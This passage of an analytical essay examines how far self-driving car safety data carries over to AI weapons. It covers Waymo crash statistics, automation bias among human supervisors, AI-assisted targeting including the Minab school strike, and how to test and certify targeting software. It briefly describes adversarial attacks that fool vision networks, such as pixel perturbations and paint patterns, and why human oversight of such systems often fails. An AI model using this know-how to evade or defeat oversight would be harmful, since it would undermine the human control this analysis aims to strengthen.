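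The rear-end pattern was also visible years before her data begin. Jang cites an analysis of California's reports from 2014 to early 2017 in which most crashes were rear-end collisions, with the test car usually struck at or near a standstill. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 168 reports from 2015 to 2019 and found that 41 percent of the cars were stopped and 10 percent were slowing down. The pattern did emerge on real roads, as Cummings says, but it could be found in test cars with people on board who could intervene, without a driverless taxi service.

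Developers also knew that people would do things their cars weren't prepared for. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues that companies should have to share safety data, mentions a test car from Google's project, now Waymo, that encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom. No designer would have put that in a simulation, but after the encounter, designers could expect more events that nobody had listed. The articulated bus, by contrast, belongs to a category that Cummings says designers had anticipated, yet it still surprised them.

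Designers didn't know how often each kind of failure would happen or which objects would trigger it until the cars drove among real buses, drivers and pedestrians. This supports Cummings' advice not to rely on simulation alone, but it doesn't show that the most serious failures are always ones nobody thought of. The school bus fault suggests that developers could find some of them earlier with a better list of tests.

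### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Several studies compare Waymo with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who worked for Waymo, covered its first 7.1 million driverless miles. They published a larger peer-reviewed study in 2025, which eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims instead of crash reports. The IIHS study is independent, though it relies on Waymo's published mileage.

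| Study | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Published crash rates | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* | 25.3 million | Claims against all drivers, and against drivers of recent models | 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, 90% fewer than drivers of recent models |
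| The 2025 study, in eWeek | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes on similar streets, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

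The main difficulty is that the company had to report nearly every contact, while human drivers report only some of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives and kept only those crashes where they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, which left 159 of 736 across all companies. Waymo instead compares only outcomes that are hard to miss, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. The two methods give similar answers, so neither is probably badly wrong.

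The comparisons favour Waymo in some ways. Nobody was inside the car in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell, by 82 percent. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so these studies don't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The studies also leave out freeways, and fatal crashes are too rare for them to establish anything about deaths yet. Human drivers in the IIHS areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, which would be only about six over Waymo's whole mileage.

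These findings about Waymo don't apply to other companies. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody can calculate comparable rates for Zoox. Cruise might have looked much worse than Waymo. Cummings' study put Waymo at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, Cruise at 3,000 and Zoox at 4,000, though she considered the comparison statistically unsound.

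She has still used the Waymo figure against the company. It is below the nearly 1,400 for Uber and Lyft drivers but far above the 224 for the average human driver. She told Land Line that Waymo was "at best" on par with the rideshare drivers. However, Waymo's 1,000 includes minor contacts, while the 224 presumably comes from police reports, as most national crash statistics do. Teoh and colleagues judged only 18 percent of Waymo's crashes serious enough to report. If the same share applied here, Waymo's figure would fall to about 180, below the average driver's.

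Cummings also told The Deep View that a fair comparison would need about 250 million miles of commercial driving. Waymo then claimed 22 million, a figure she disputed. Waymo has since passed her threshold, and its advantage has persisted.

### What the remote staff do

In the Geneva paper, Cummings makes a different objection, that no company operates a true self-driving car. People in remote centers assist all of them, so she calls any claim that AI drives better than humans false. She says these staff either interpret a scene and tell the car what to do, or take over and drive it from a remote cockpit. Some companies probably mix the two.

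Waymo describes its remote assistance as a form of advice. When a car meets something unusual, it can request information about its surroundings from a person. Waymo says an outside audit found that the cars still count as autonomous by industry standards. The federal database can't be used to check Waymo's description because, as Teoh and colleagues note, it doesn't separate advice from remote driving. For driverless trips, Cruise listed a remote operator and Waymo listed none, although it is known to use remote assistance.

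Self-driving car services rely on human staff. Cummings told The Deep View that Cruise had admitted to needing 1.7 people per car. She told Physics Today that during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for remote operators. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research center, noted that the cars could not have received help at all if the outage had also cut off all wireless communication.

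Cummings is therefore right that the crash rates reflect the performance of cars and staff together. But a person who answers a car's requests for help can't brake for a child who runs into the road, because the emergency is over before anyone has read the request. Waymo says its software handles such emergencies alone. Remote staff may prevent some crashes earlier, for instance by telling a car that the lane ahead is closed. To separate the two contributions, a researcher would need to know how often the cars request help and what happens when they get no answer. Without that information, it is an overstatement to say that AI alone drives better than people or to dismiss the software's part in the results.

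### What carries over to weapons

Waymo's cars pass Cummings' 2019 test (better results than people) but fail her 2025 test (predictable errors). They injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but outsiders can't predict when one will brake for nothing or misjudge a school bus. If regulators had applied the 2025 test to cars, they would have kept Waymo off the road, and more people would probably have been hurt.

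A military can't assume that a weapon would do as well. Cars already have trouble with distribution shift, even on well-mapped streets. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 1.1 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 1.6 in San Francisco and 3.6 in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. Cummings acknowledged to The Deep View that Waymo had been "pretty safe" in cities but expected freeway speeds to be a much harder test. A company can postpone freeway driving until it is ready, but an army often can't choose where it fights, and battlefield smoke and wreckage may not resemble anything a weapon's software has processed before.

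Waymo also learns from far more experience than any weapon will have. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, and a crash is hard to overlook because it damages the car and usually involves another driver who complains. A drone might be used a few hundred times in a war. If it destroys a farm truck that its software labelled a tank, the only people who know about the mistake may be dead or on the other side. The military may then record the strike as a success, and the developers may never learn that there is an error to correct.

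Cummings gives the example of a juggler in an intersection, whom a self-driving car might not recognize until its developers had collected enough pictures of jugglers. Rotating lights, like those on fire trucks, are a harder problem because they confuse computer vision and, she says, nobody knows how to prevent it. She suggests that cars pull over until the lights are gone. That precaution is reasonable on the road, where people rarely try to fool the cars, but an enemy who discovered that flashing lights made a drone hold back would put them on every vehicle.

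Pulling over is the standard safe response for a car, although the Cruise accident and the San Francisco outage show that it can go wrong. A drone can similarly hold its fire, but a missile in flight can't stop to wait for instructions.

The percentages in Cummings' table don't carry over to offensive weapons, because the mix of errors would be different. For a car, failing to detect a pedestrian is usually much worse than braking for a shadow, so its designers have good reason to accept false alarms. For an offensive weapon, a false detection is worse because it may kill the people in a truck, while a missed tank is a lost opportunity. Designers would therefore set the weapon's software to require more evidence before it acts.

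In the 2025 paper, Cummings objects that states let companies improve their cars while putting the public at risk, and she thinks doing the same with weapons would be indefensible. The early California tests suggest a less dangerous way to learn. Those cars drove in real traffic with a person at the wheel, and the reports revealed the pattern of rear-end collisions years before driverless taxis became common. A military could similarly run identification software on real reconnaissance flights, with nobody acting on its labels, and have analysts check the labels afterwards.

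## Why human supervision may not catch the errors

A person supervising an attack has to catch an error before the weapon hits, whereas analysts who check a drone's labels after a reconnaissance flight can take as long as they need. Officials say there is a "human in the loop" when someone must approve each attack, and a "human on the loop" when the weapon can act by itself but someone can stop it. Cummings doubts that either arrangement is reliable. People react slowly, work under time pressure and get too many false alarms. They also tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

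### Reaction time and false alarms

Even an attentive person needs at least half a second to react, and in that time a Tomahawk missile cruising at about 550 miles per hour travels some 120 meters. That minimum applies to someone who already knows the right response. Noticing that a supposed barracks has a playground, and finding out why, takes much longer. This lag is a good reason not to rely on a last-second abort, but it hardly matters for a strike planned days ahead, so it is a poor argument against having a person approve targets beforehand.

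False alarms are a problem even when there is more time. Suppose a drone's software scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are tanks. It detects 9 of the tanks but also mislabels 5 percent of the other 990 vehicles, about 50, as tanks. The operator receives about 59 alerts, and about 50 of them are false. People who get that many false alarms begin to respond slowly to alerts or ignore them, so this operator may dismiss a real tank. The developers could raise the software's threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more tanks.

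Better software makes fewer errors, but each one is harder for a person to notice. If the software is wrong once in a thousand cases, the operator may see hundreds of correct recommendations before the first bad one, and will have had little practice at spotting it.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *The AI Danger In the Making* quotes a 2021 National Academies study on decades of research into how people work with automation. The study found that people often have a poor understanding of what the system is doing, lose track of the situation, perform badly when they have to step in, and lose their manual skills. The society wants AI to show its overseers how well it is performing and whether it can handle the situation ahead. That would help, but developers who could build such a display would already have solved much of the problem of predicting errors.

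### Experiments on automation bias

Cummings was studying automation bias long before she wrote about chatbots. When the US Navy was preparing a version of the Tomahawk missile that controllers could redirect in flight, she and a colleague tested a simple decision aid for the task. They found a potential for automation bias, and higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. In another experiment, people planning Tomahawk strikes used the automation significantly more often when time was short.

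Cummings (2006) also argued, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that an interface can create a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they cause, so that they feel less responsible for it. If so, the interface weakens one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved.

In a much larger experiment, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also varied with the difficulty of the task and with whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.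 The researchers measured people's knowledge and did not assign it, so the experiment can't establish whether a short training course could do more harm than none.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated a lethal decision more closely in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of pictures, each labeled as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its label, said which it was, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave them advice, and they could change their minds. They didn't know that the advice was random. When it contradicted them, they reversed their decision about 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

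These participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, and it is reasonable to defer to an adviser who seems capable when you are unsure. An analyst who can zoom in on the picture or ask for another should do better, but one who has only seconds and sees only what the software displays is in much the same position as the participants.

Neither experiment tested soldiers at work. Samotin and colleagues (2026) write that evidence on how militaries interact with AI remains limited. They used a survey experiment to test theories about how susceptible militaries are to automation bias, but answering a survey is very different from approving a strike. Professional training probably doesn't remove the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and finds that interfaces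 contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as a radar-seeking missile, and the plane's electronic signal identifying it as friendly was not working. On April 2, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the plane for a ballistic missile. Between the two accidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the plane.

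People supervised the batteries, but Cummings has written that these operators had only ten seconds to veto the system's choice, worked with confusing displays and lacked training. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

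The Patriot followed rules that people had written, which is the type of AI Cummings is willing to allow in weapons. An engineer could have read the rule that misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile, but the operators still couldn't correct the error in time. Readable logic helps the people who test a weapon beforehand more than those who supervise it in combat. Removing the automation wouldn't eliminate these errors either, because the F-15 pilots who shot down the Black Hawks in 1994 had misidentified friendly aircraft by eye.

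### Twenty seconds for each recommendation

Suppose an operator has 20 seconds to review each of 100 recommended targets, or 33 minutes and 20 seconds in total. Ten of the recommendations are wrong, and the operator approves all 90 that are right.

| Share of wrong recommendations the operator catches | Wrong ones stopped | Wrong ones approved | Wrong share of all approved targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
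| 90% | 9 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10% |

With 1,000 recommendations and the same error rate, an operator who catches 90 percent of the errors still approves 10 wrong targets, and one who catches half approves 50. Raising the catch rate from 50 to 90 percent prevents four-fifths of the bad strikes, so the quality of the review matters a great deal.

The result in the last row is realistic when the reviewer and the software rely on the same faulty record. If the database lists a school as a barracks, a reviewer who checks the recommendation against the database will approve it, whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour. Adding a second reviewer who consults the same outdated record doesn't help, and all 10 errors still get through. If the two reviewers instead work from different information and each independently catches half of the errors, only 2.5 of the 10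 get past both on average.

### Whether advice is safer than autonomy

Software that recommends targets but doesn't fire is called a decision-support system. Maven is the leading American example. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover such software, even though the software recommends targets and ranks courses of action for commanders. They think it has escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume it leaves people in control.

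Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects the distinction. Khlaaf argues that the only difference between an AI system that advises on targets and an autonomous weapon is often a person who is likely to defer to the machine. Anthropic has said that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which Khlaaf thinks implies that they are also too unreliable to advise on targets. Cummings reaches a similar conclusion about generative AI.

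Khlaaf supports the argument by saying that generative AI is often about 50 percent accurate. That is too sweeping, since hallucination rates vary enormously with the task and the model. But the argument would still hold for any model that makes too many mistakes to act alone, provided that the human reviewer catches few of them.

Defenders of decision support reply that reviewers add context and accountability. A reviewer may know that refugees moved into a district last week, or may be able to ask for a new photograph. Before the Belgrade bombing, for instance, an intelligence officer warned of a mistake, but the warning did not stop the strike. Reviewers can also be identified and taken to court, which gives them a reason to be careful, though punishing somebody after a strike doesn't help the people it killed.

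Going by the table above, I think Khlaaf's inference holds when the reviewer catches almost no errors but fails when the reviewer catches nine in ten, because the person and the model together make a tenth as many mistakes as the model alone. So a model that is unfit to fire a weapon can still be useful to an analyst who has time and separate information.

Militaries would need to measure the error rate of the person and software together, but the public figures are for each alone. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Those numbers are old, and the software has probably improved. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence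 that early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after American forces began using the AI, though the timing alone can't show that the software was responsible.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The largest known test of such software is the war against Iran that the United States began on February 28, 2026, as Operation Epic Fury. According to Klare, senior officials have said that Maven helped identify the top-priority targets and choose the weapons. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the war was "proving the power and scope" of this way of fighting and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users.

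Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites reports that the military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. The US military could assign that many reviewers, so if they had too little time, that was because commanders chose the pace.

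Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times reported in March that Anthropic's model works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says, citing earlier reports, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if officers turned the points of interest into targets. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to ban generative AI from targeting but allow it elsewhere.

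The missile strike on the primary school in Minab happened that first day. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026), for example, gives at least 175 dead. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October.

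The site had once been part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite pictures taken years before the strike showed a playground, separate entrances, and walls dividing the school from the base. Officials familiar with the investigation say that some analysts noticed these changes but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the computer systems did not share data.

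According to EconoTimes, unnamed people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven included the school, which military records still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, among the sites it recommended for the first day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

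Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to people and outdated information. It says reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account. People let the record go out of date, the software passed it on, and other people trusted the result. Both accounts explain the strike without a hallucination, so a method of predicting hallucinations would not have prevented it.

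People working more slowly without AI might have made the same mistake, as the CIA did in Belgrade. If CNN's sources are also right about the ignored alerts, staff trusted the software's target recommendation but overrode its warnings. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could be good at the tedious work of comparing thousands of old and new photographs, but this would help only if somebody acted on the differences it found.

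On September 16, 2026, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics center. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics think than of what happened in Minab.

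### Meaningful human control and its critics

The phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to define what a person must contribute beyond being present. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises this concern about decision support as well as weapons, because militaries now use AI when deciding whom to target and weighing the expected harm to civilians.

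In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that meaningful human control should be the guiding standard for targeting, and thinks the Pentagon already applies it in a disjointed form. DiNapoli says the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is "in the loop", because the answer depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The phrase also sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, and it draws attention away from the people who designed the system or prepared the target earlier.

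The standard can have fairly definite content. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from a Washington think tank, found three components of control in existing weapons:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon in a realistic environment, and operators have proper training.

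CNAS took no position on whether countries should adopt the term. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Congress with a similar minimum: a human operator must approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

Minab is a good test of whether these words make a difference. If Petraeus is right, there was a human in the loop. But on the reported facts, the people approving the target had too little information to judge whether it was lawful, so the strike fails both the CNAS test and the letter's. A defender can also say that vagueness is normal in law. Proportionality is no more exact, and courts and armies have worked out what it means by applying it to cases.

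Cummings objects that engineers can't work out what to build from a standard this open to interpretation. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in more than a dozen years of UN talks. Some governments think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises it by writing part of the targeting software years before the attack. Holland Michel also finds the word too passive, since an operator could have a kill switch and never think about using it. He proposes "mindful" control, under which the operator must be attentive and actively question the system's recommendation. For example, the interface could block approval until the operator had used other sources to check for civilians nearby.

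That last suggestion is more useful than the new adjective, "mindful", because an investigator can more easily verify that a check took place than that somebody was mindful. The check takes time, so it suits planned strikes but is of little use against an incoming rocket. Cummings would still want proof that the weapon works, but the CNAS list already includes realistic testing, so her certification is closer to some versions of meaningful human control than she suggests.

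Even a careful operator needs a source that doesn't contain the software's mistake. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. At Minab, an officer could have met that requirement by consulting the military database, which still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, though a recent photograph would have been a better check.

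## How decision logic is tested and how much a test can prove

People supervising an attack may miss the software's errors, so testers have to find as many as possible before anyone uses the weapon. They can read the code, count the software's mistakes on examples, try to break the system, simulate its missions, prove theorems about it, test it on a range or observe it in use. A good result means something different for each method, and it usually gives less assurance than a buyer wants.

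### Tracing code to requirements

Aviation regulators accept airliner software that meets a standard called DO-178C. Developers write down what the software must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, and link these to the lines of code that carry them out and the tests that check them. An inspector can follow these links in either direction between a requirement and its code. Developers also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Where a fault could bring down the aircraft, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

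A missile-defence program might classify an object as hostile if it is fast and sends no friendly code. Three tests are enough for this rule. A fast object without a code should be classified as hostile, but a slow object without a code or a fast object with one should not. A program could pass all three tests and still classify an airliner with a broken transmitter as hostile. The tests show that the code meets its requirements, but somebody still has to notice if a requirement is wrong.

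A neural network lacks the links from requirements to code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that the network's behaviour comes from its training and weights, which no requirements document specifies. Code coverage is also almost meaningless, because testing the network on a single photograph can run every line of its code.

Developers have applied the usual aviation process to machine learning for a few less critical jobs, such as recognizing runway signs. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the limit so far at level C, the third of five levels of criticality, and write that the standard methods are insufficient above it. Software that chooses what a weapon hits would presumably belong at the most critical level.

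### Labeled cases and how many a tester needs

An alternative is benchmarking, which means giving the software cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* calls this the standard approach and says the Pentagon and Silicon Valley both still struggle to tell whether AI works in the real world. Even when the test cases resemble real ones, surprisingly many are needed to show that errors are rare.

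Suppose a system makes errors at a rate *p*. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out the possibility that the system is this bad and was just lucky. By the usual convention, the chance of such luck must be at most 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

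For one error in 1,000, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate. The "95 percent confidence" that testers report means that a system with an error rate of *p* or worse would fail one or more trials in at least 95 percent of such test series. It does not mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of being good.

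| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if the plan allows one failure | Time for the failure-free series at 100 trials a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | 8 years |

The trials have to be independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. A drone that films a truck for a minute may collect 1,800 pictures of it, but if the software mislabels the first picture, it will probably mislabel most of the others. Those pictures are closer to one trial than to 1,800. A developer who counts them separately can claim a very low error rate after filming only a few dozen trucks.

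### The "five-digit accuracy" threshold

In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*. It proposed that Congress prohibit AI in defense systems that fell below "five-digit accuracy", or 99.999 percent. The Pentagon's AI office would work out how to measure that accuracy.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system met this threshold, testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. A language model could answer that many written questions quickly if somebody had prepared the questions and answers. Field trials with real vehicles would take more than eight years at 100 trials a day. The system would also have to be much better than the threshold to be likely to pass. A system with an error rate of exactly one in 100,000 would fail at least once in 95 percent of such test series.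 To have an 80 percent chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about one in 1.3 million.

People would fall far short of the institute's threshold. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with rotated objects, people with unlimited time were right in 98.9 percent of cases. A system that made a tenth as many errors would still make about a hundred times as many as the institute allows. If the alternative to the software is a human analyst, applying the threshold could leave the worse of the two in the job.

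The institute attributed the number to Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first AI chief, saying he had demanded this accuracy of all AI in defense operations. It cited a VentureBeat report of a talk Martell gave to hackers in August 2023. In that report, Martell asks for "five nines" when a soldier in the field consults a language model about setting up new equipment, where a made-up instruction could cause an explosion. In an interview published by SecurityWeek, Martell was asked whether computer vision could distinguish friend from foe. He answered that the military had to decide what precision it would accept for each use and test against that, so "we can't generalize".

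Martell's approach is more sensible than a single threshold. A program that sorts spare parts can be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone, and some mistakes in targeting are much worse than others. But the institute at least proposed a number, and Cummings has not. Without one, nobody can work out how many trials her certification would take.

### When targets are rare

A single accuracy figure also may not show how often the software is wrong when it reports a target. Suppose one vehicle in 200 is a tank, and a drone's software detects 95 percent of tanks and mislabels 1 percent of other vehicles as tanks. If the drone scans 20,000 vehicles, the software will correctly label 95 of the 100 tanks and mislabel 199 of the 19,900 other vehicles. Only 95 of its 294 "tank" labels, or about 32 percent, will be correct.

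The software's overall accuracy in this example is 99 percent. A program that never labeled a vehicle a tank would be more accurate, at 99.5 percent. If only one vehicle in 200,000 were a tank, the same useless program would be right 99.9995 percent of the time and meet the institute's threshold.

A tester who uses as many tanks as other vehicles could easily overlook the problem. With 10,000 of each, the software would produce 9,500 correct "tank" labels and 100 wrong ones, so 99 percent of the "tank" labels would be right. Only the mix of vehicles has changed, not the software. A useful certificate would therefore give the share of tanks the software misses and the share of other vehicles it mislabels as tanks, so that commanders could combine them with their own estimate of how common tanks are.

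Reducing the false labels helps most. If the software mislabeled 0.1 percent of other vehicles as tanks instead of 1 percent, the share of its "tank" labels that were right would rise from 32 to about 83 percent. A second look would help even more, raising the share from 32 to about 98 percent, if its errors were independent of those in the first look. The errors usually aren't independent, because a truck that resembles a tank in one picture is more likely than other trucks to resemble one in the next.

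### Better than which humans

Cummings' 2019 standard requires an autonomous weapon to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" against moving or newly discovered targets. Suppose that people misidentify 2 percent of vehicles and the weapon misidentifies 1 percent. For two groups of equal size, statisticians use roughly this formula for the number of trials each group needs:

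*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With error rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials each for the weapon and for people.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. About 50 trials each would have been enough to confirm the gap in the old Pentagon figures for Maven, which identified 60 percent of objects correctly while human analysts identified 84 percent. Distinguishing an error rate of 1 percent from one of 1.1 percent takes about 163,000 trials each. It therefore matters what Cummings means by "significantly". If she means statistically significant, a manufacturer with enough money for testing could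 certify a weapon that was barely better than people. If she means "much better", she would have to specify by how much.

Getting 2,300 independent trials from people is hard. If 23 pilots each judge 100 vehicles, their 2,300 judgments are not all independent, because a pilot who confuses one type of truck with a tank will keep doing so. Pilots also behave differently when they know that nobody is shooting at them. A test in a quiet room would overstate how well they perform in combat, and it would overstate the weapon's performance too if the images it used were free of smoke.

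The result of a trial could depend on which people the weapon is compared with. A hurried pilot is easier to outperform than an analyst who can zoom in and ask a colleague, so a manufacturer would prefer to compare its weapon with the pilot. A fair trial compares the weapon with whoever would otherwise make the decision, given the time and software that person would have. For example, if the weapon would replace a pilot who has three seconds to decide, the pilots in the trial should also get three seconds.

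Software that outperforms people may also still make too many wrongful attacks. Suppose that, in the example of the drone that scans 20,000 vehicles, human observers also detect 95 percent of the tanks but mislabel 2 percent of the other vehicles. Only 19 percent of their "tank" labels would be right, compared with 32 percent of the software's. The software would pass Cummings' test on this measure, but two-thirds of the vehicles it attacked would not be tanks. A certifying body would need an absolute limit on wrongful attacks as well as a comparison with people.

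### Attacking the system and simulating its missions

An error rate from ordinary test cases is a poor predictor of how often a system will fail when an enemy can choose the cases, so testers also attack the system themselves. In a common automated attack, a program changes every pixel of a picture very slightly, in whichever direction makes the right label less likely, and repeats this until the label changes or the program reaches a preset limit. People can attack a system too. Martell told hackers in 2023 that the Pentagon could not decide what to accept from language models until it knew how they broke.

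A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness and gives its developers an example to study, but a failed attack proves much less, because a cleverer one might work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems whose designers planted inputs that break the network but are hard for standard attacks to find. A tester who relied on those attacks could easily declare such a network safe.

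The share of attacks that succeed is different from the network's error rate on ordinary pictures. A program that searches for pictures that fool the network might find one in half of its attempts, even if the network is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary ones. But an enemy needs only one reliable trick, such as a paint pattern that makes the network classify a tank as a bus, and can then use it on every tank. For a weapon, the worst case that testers can find may therefore be a more useful measure than average accuracy.

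Simulation allows testers to repeat encounters that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. Developers used it heavily for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones which way to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* (2017) mentions a test with 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all the encounters were independent and none produced a failure, testers could infer an error rate below about one in 500,000, but only for encounters like the simulated ones. According to the paper, such testing is insufficient for a neural network because distances and angles vary continuously, and a wrong answer could lie between the values tested.

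For a vision system, the difference between the simulator and the world is a bigger problem, and more computing power doesn't help with it. If nobody programs mud on the camera lens, the lens stays clean in all 1.5 million encounters. Simulated people also do only what their programmers thought of.

### Proofs about small networks

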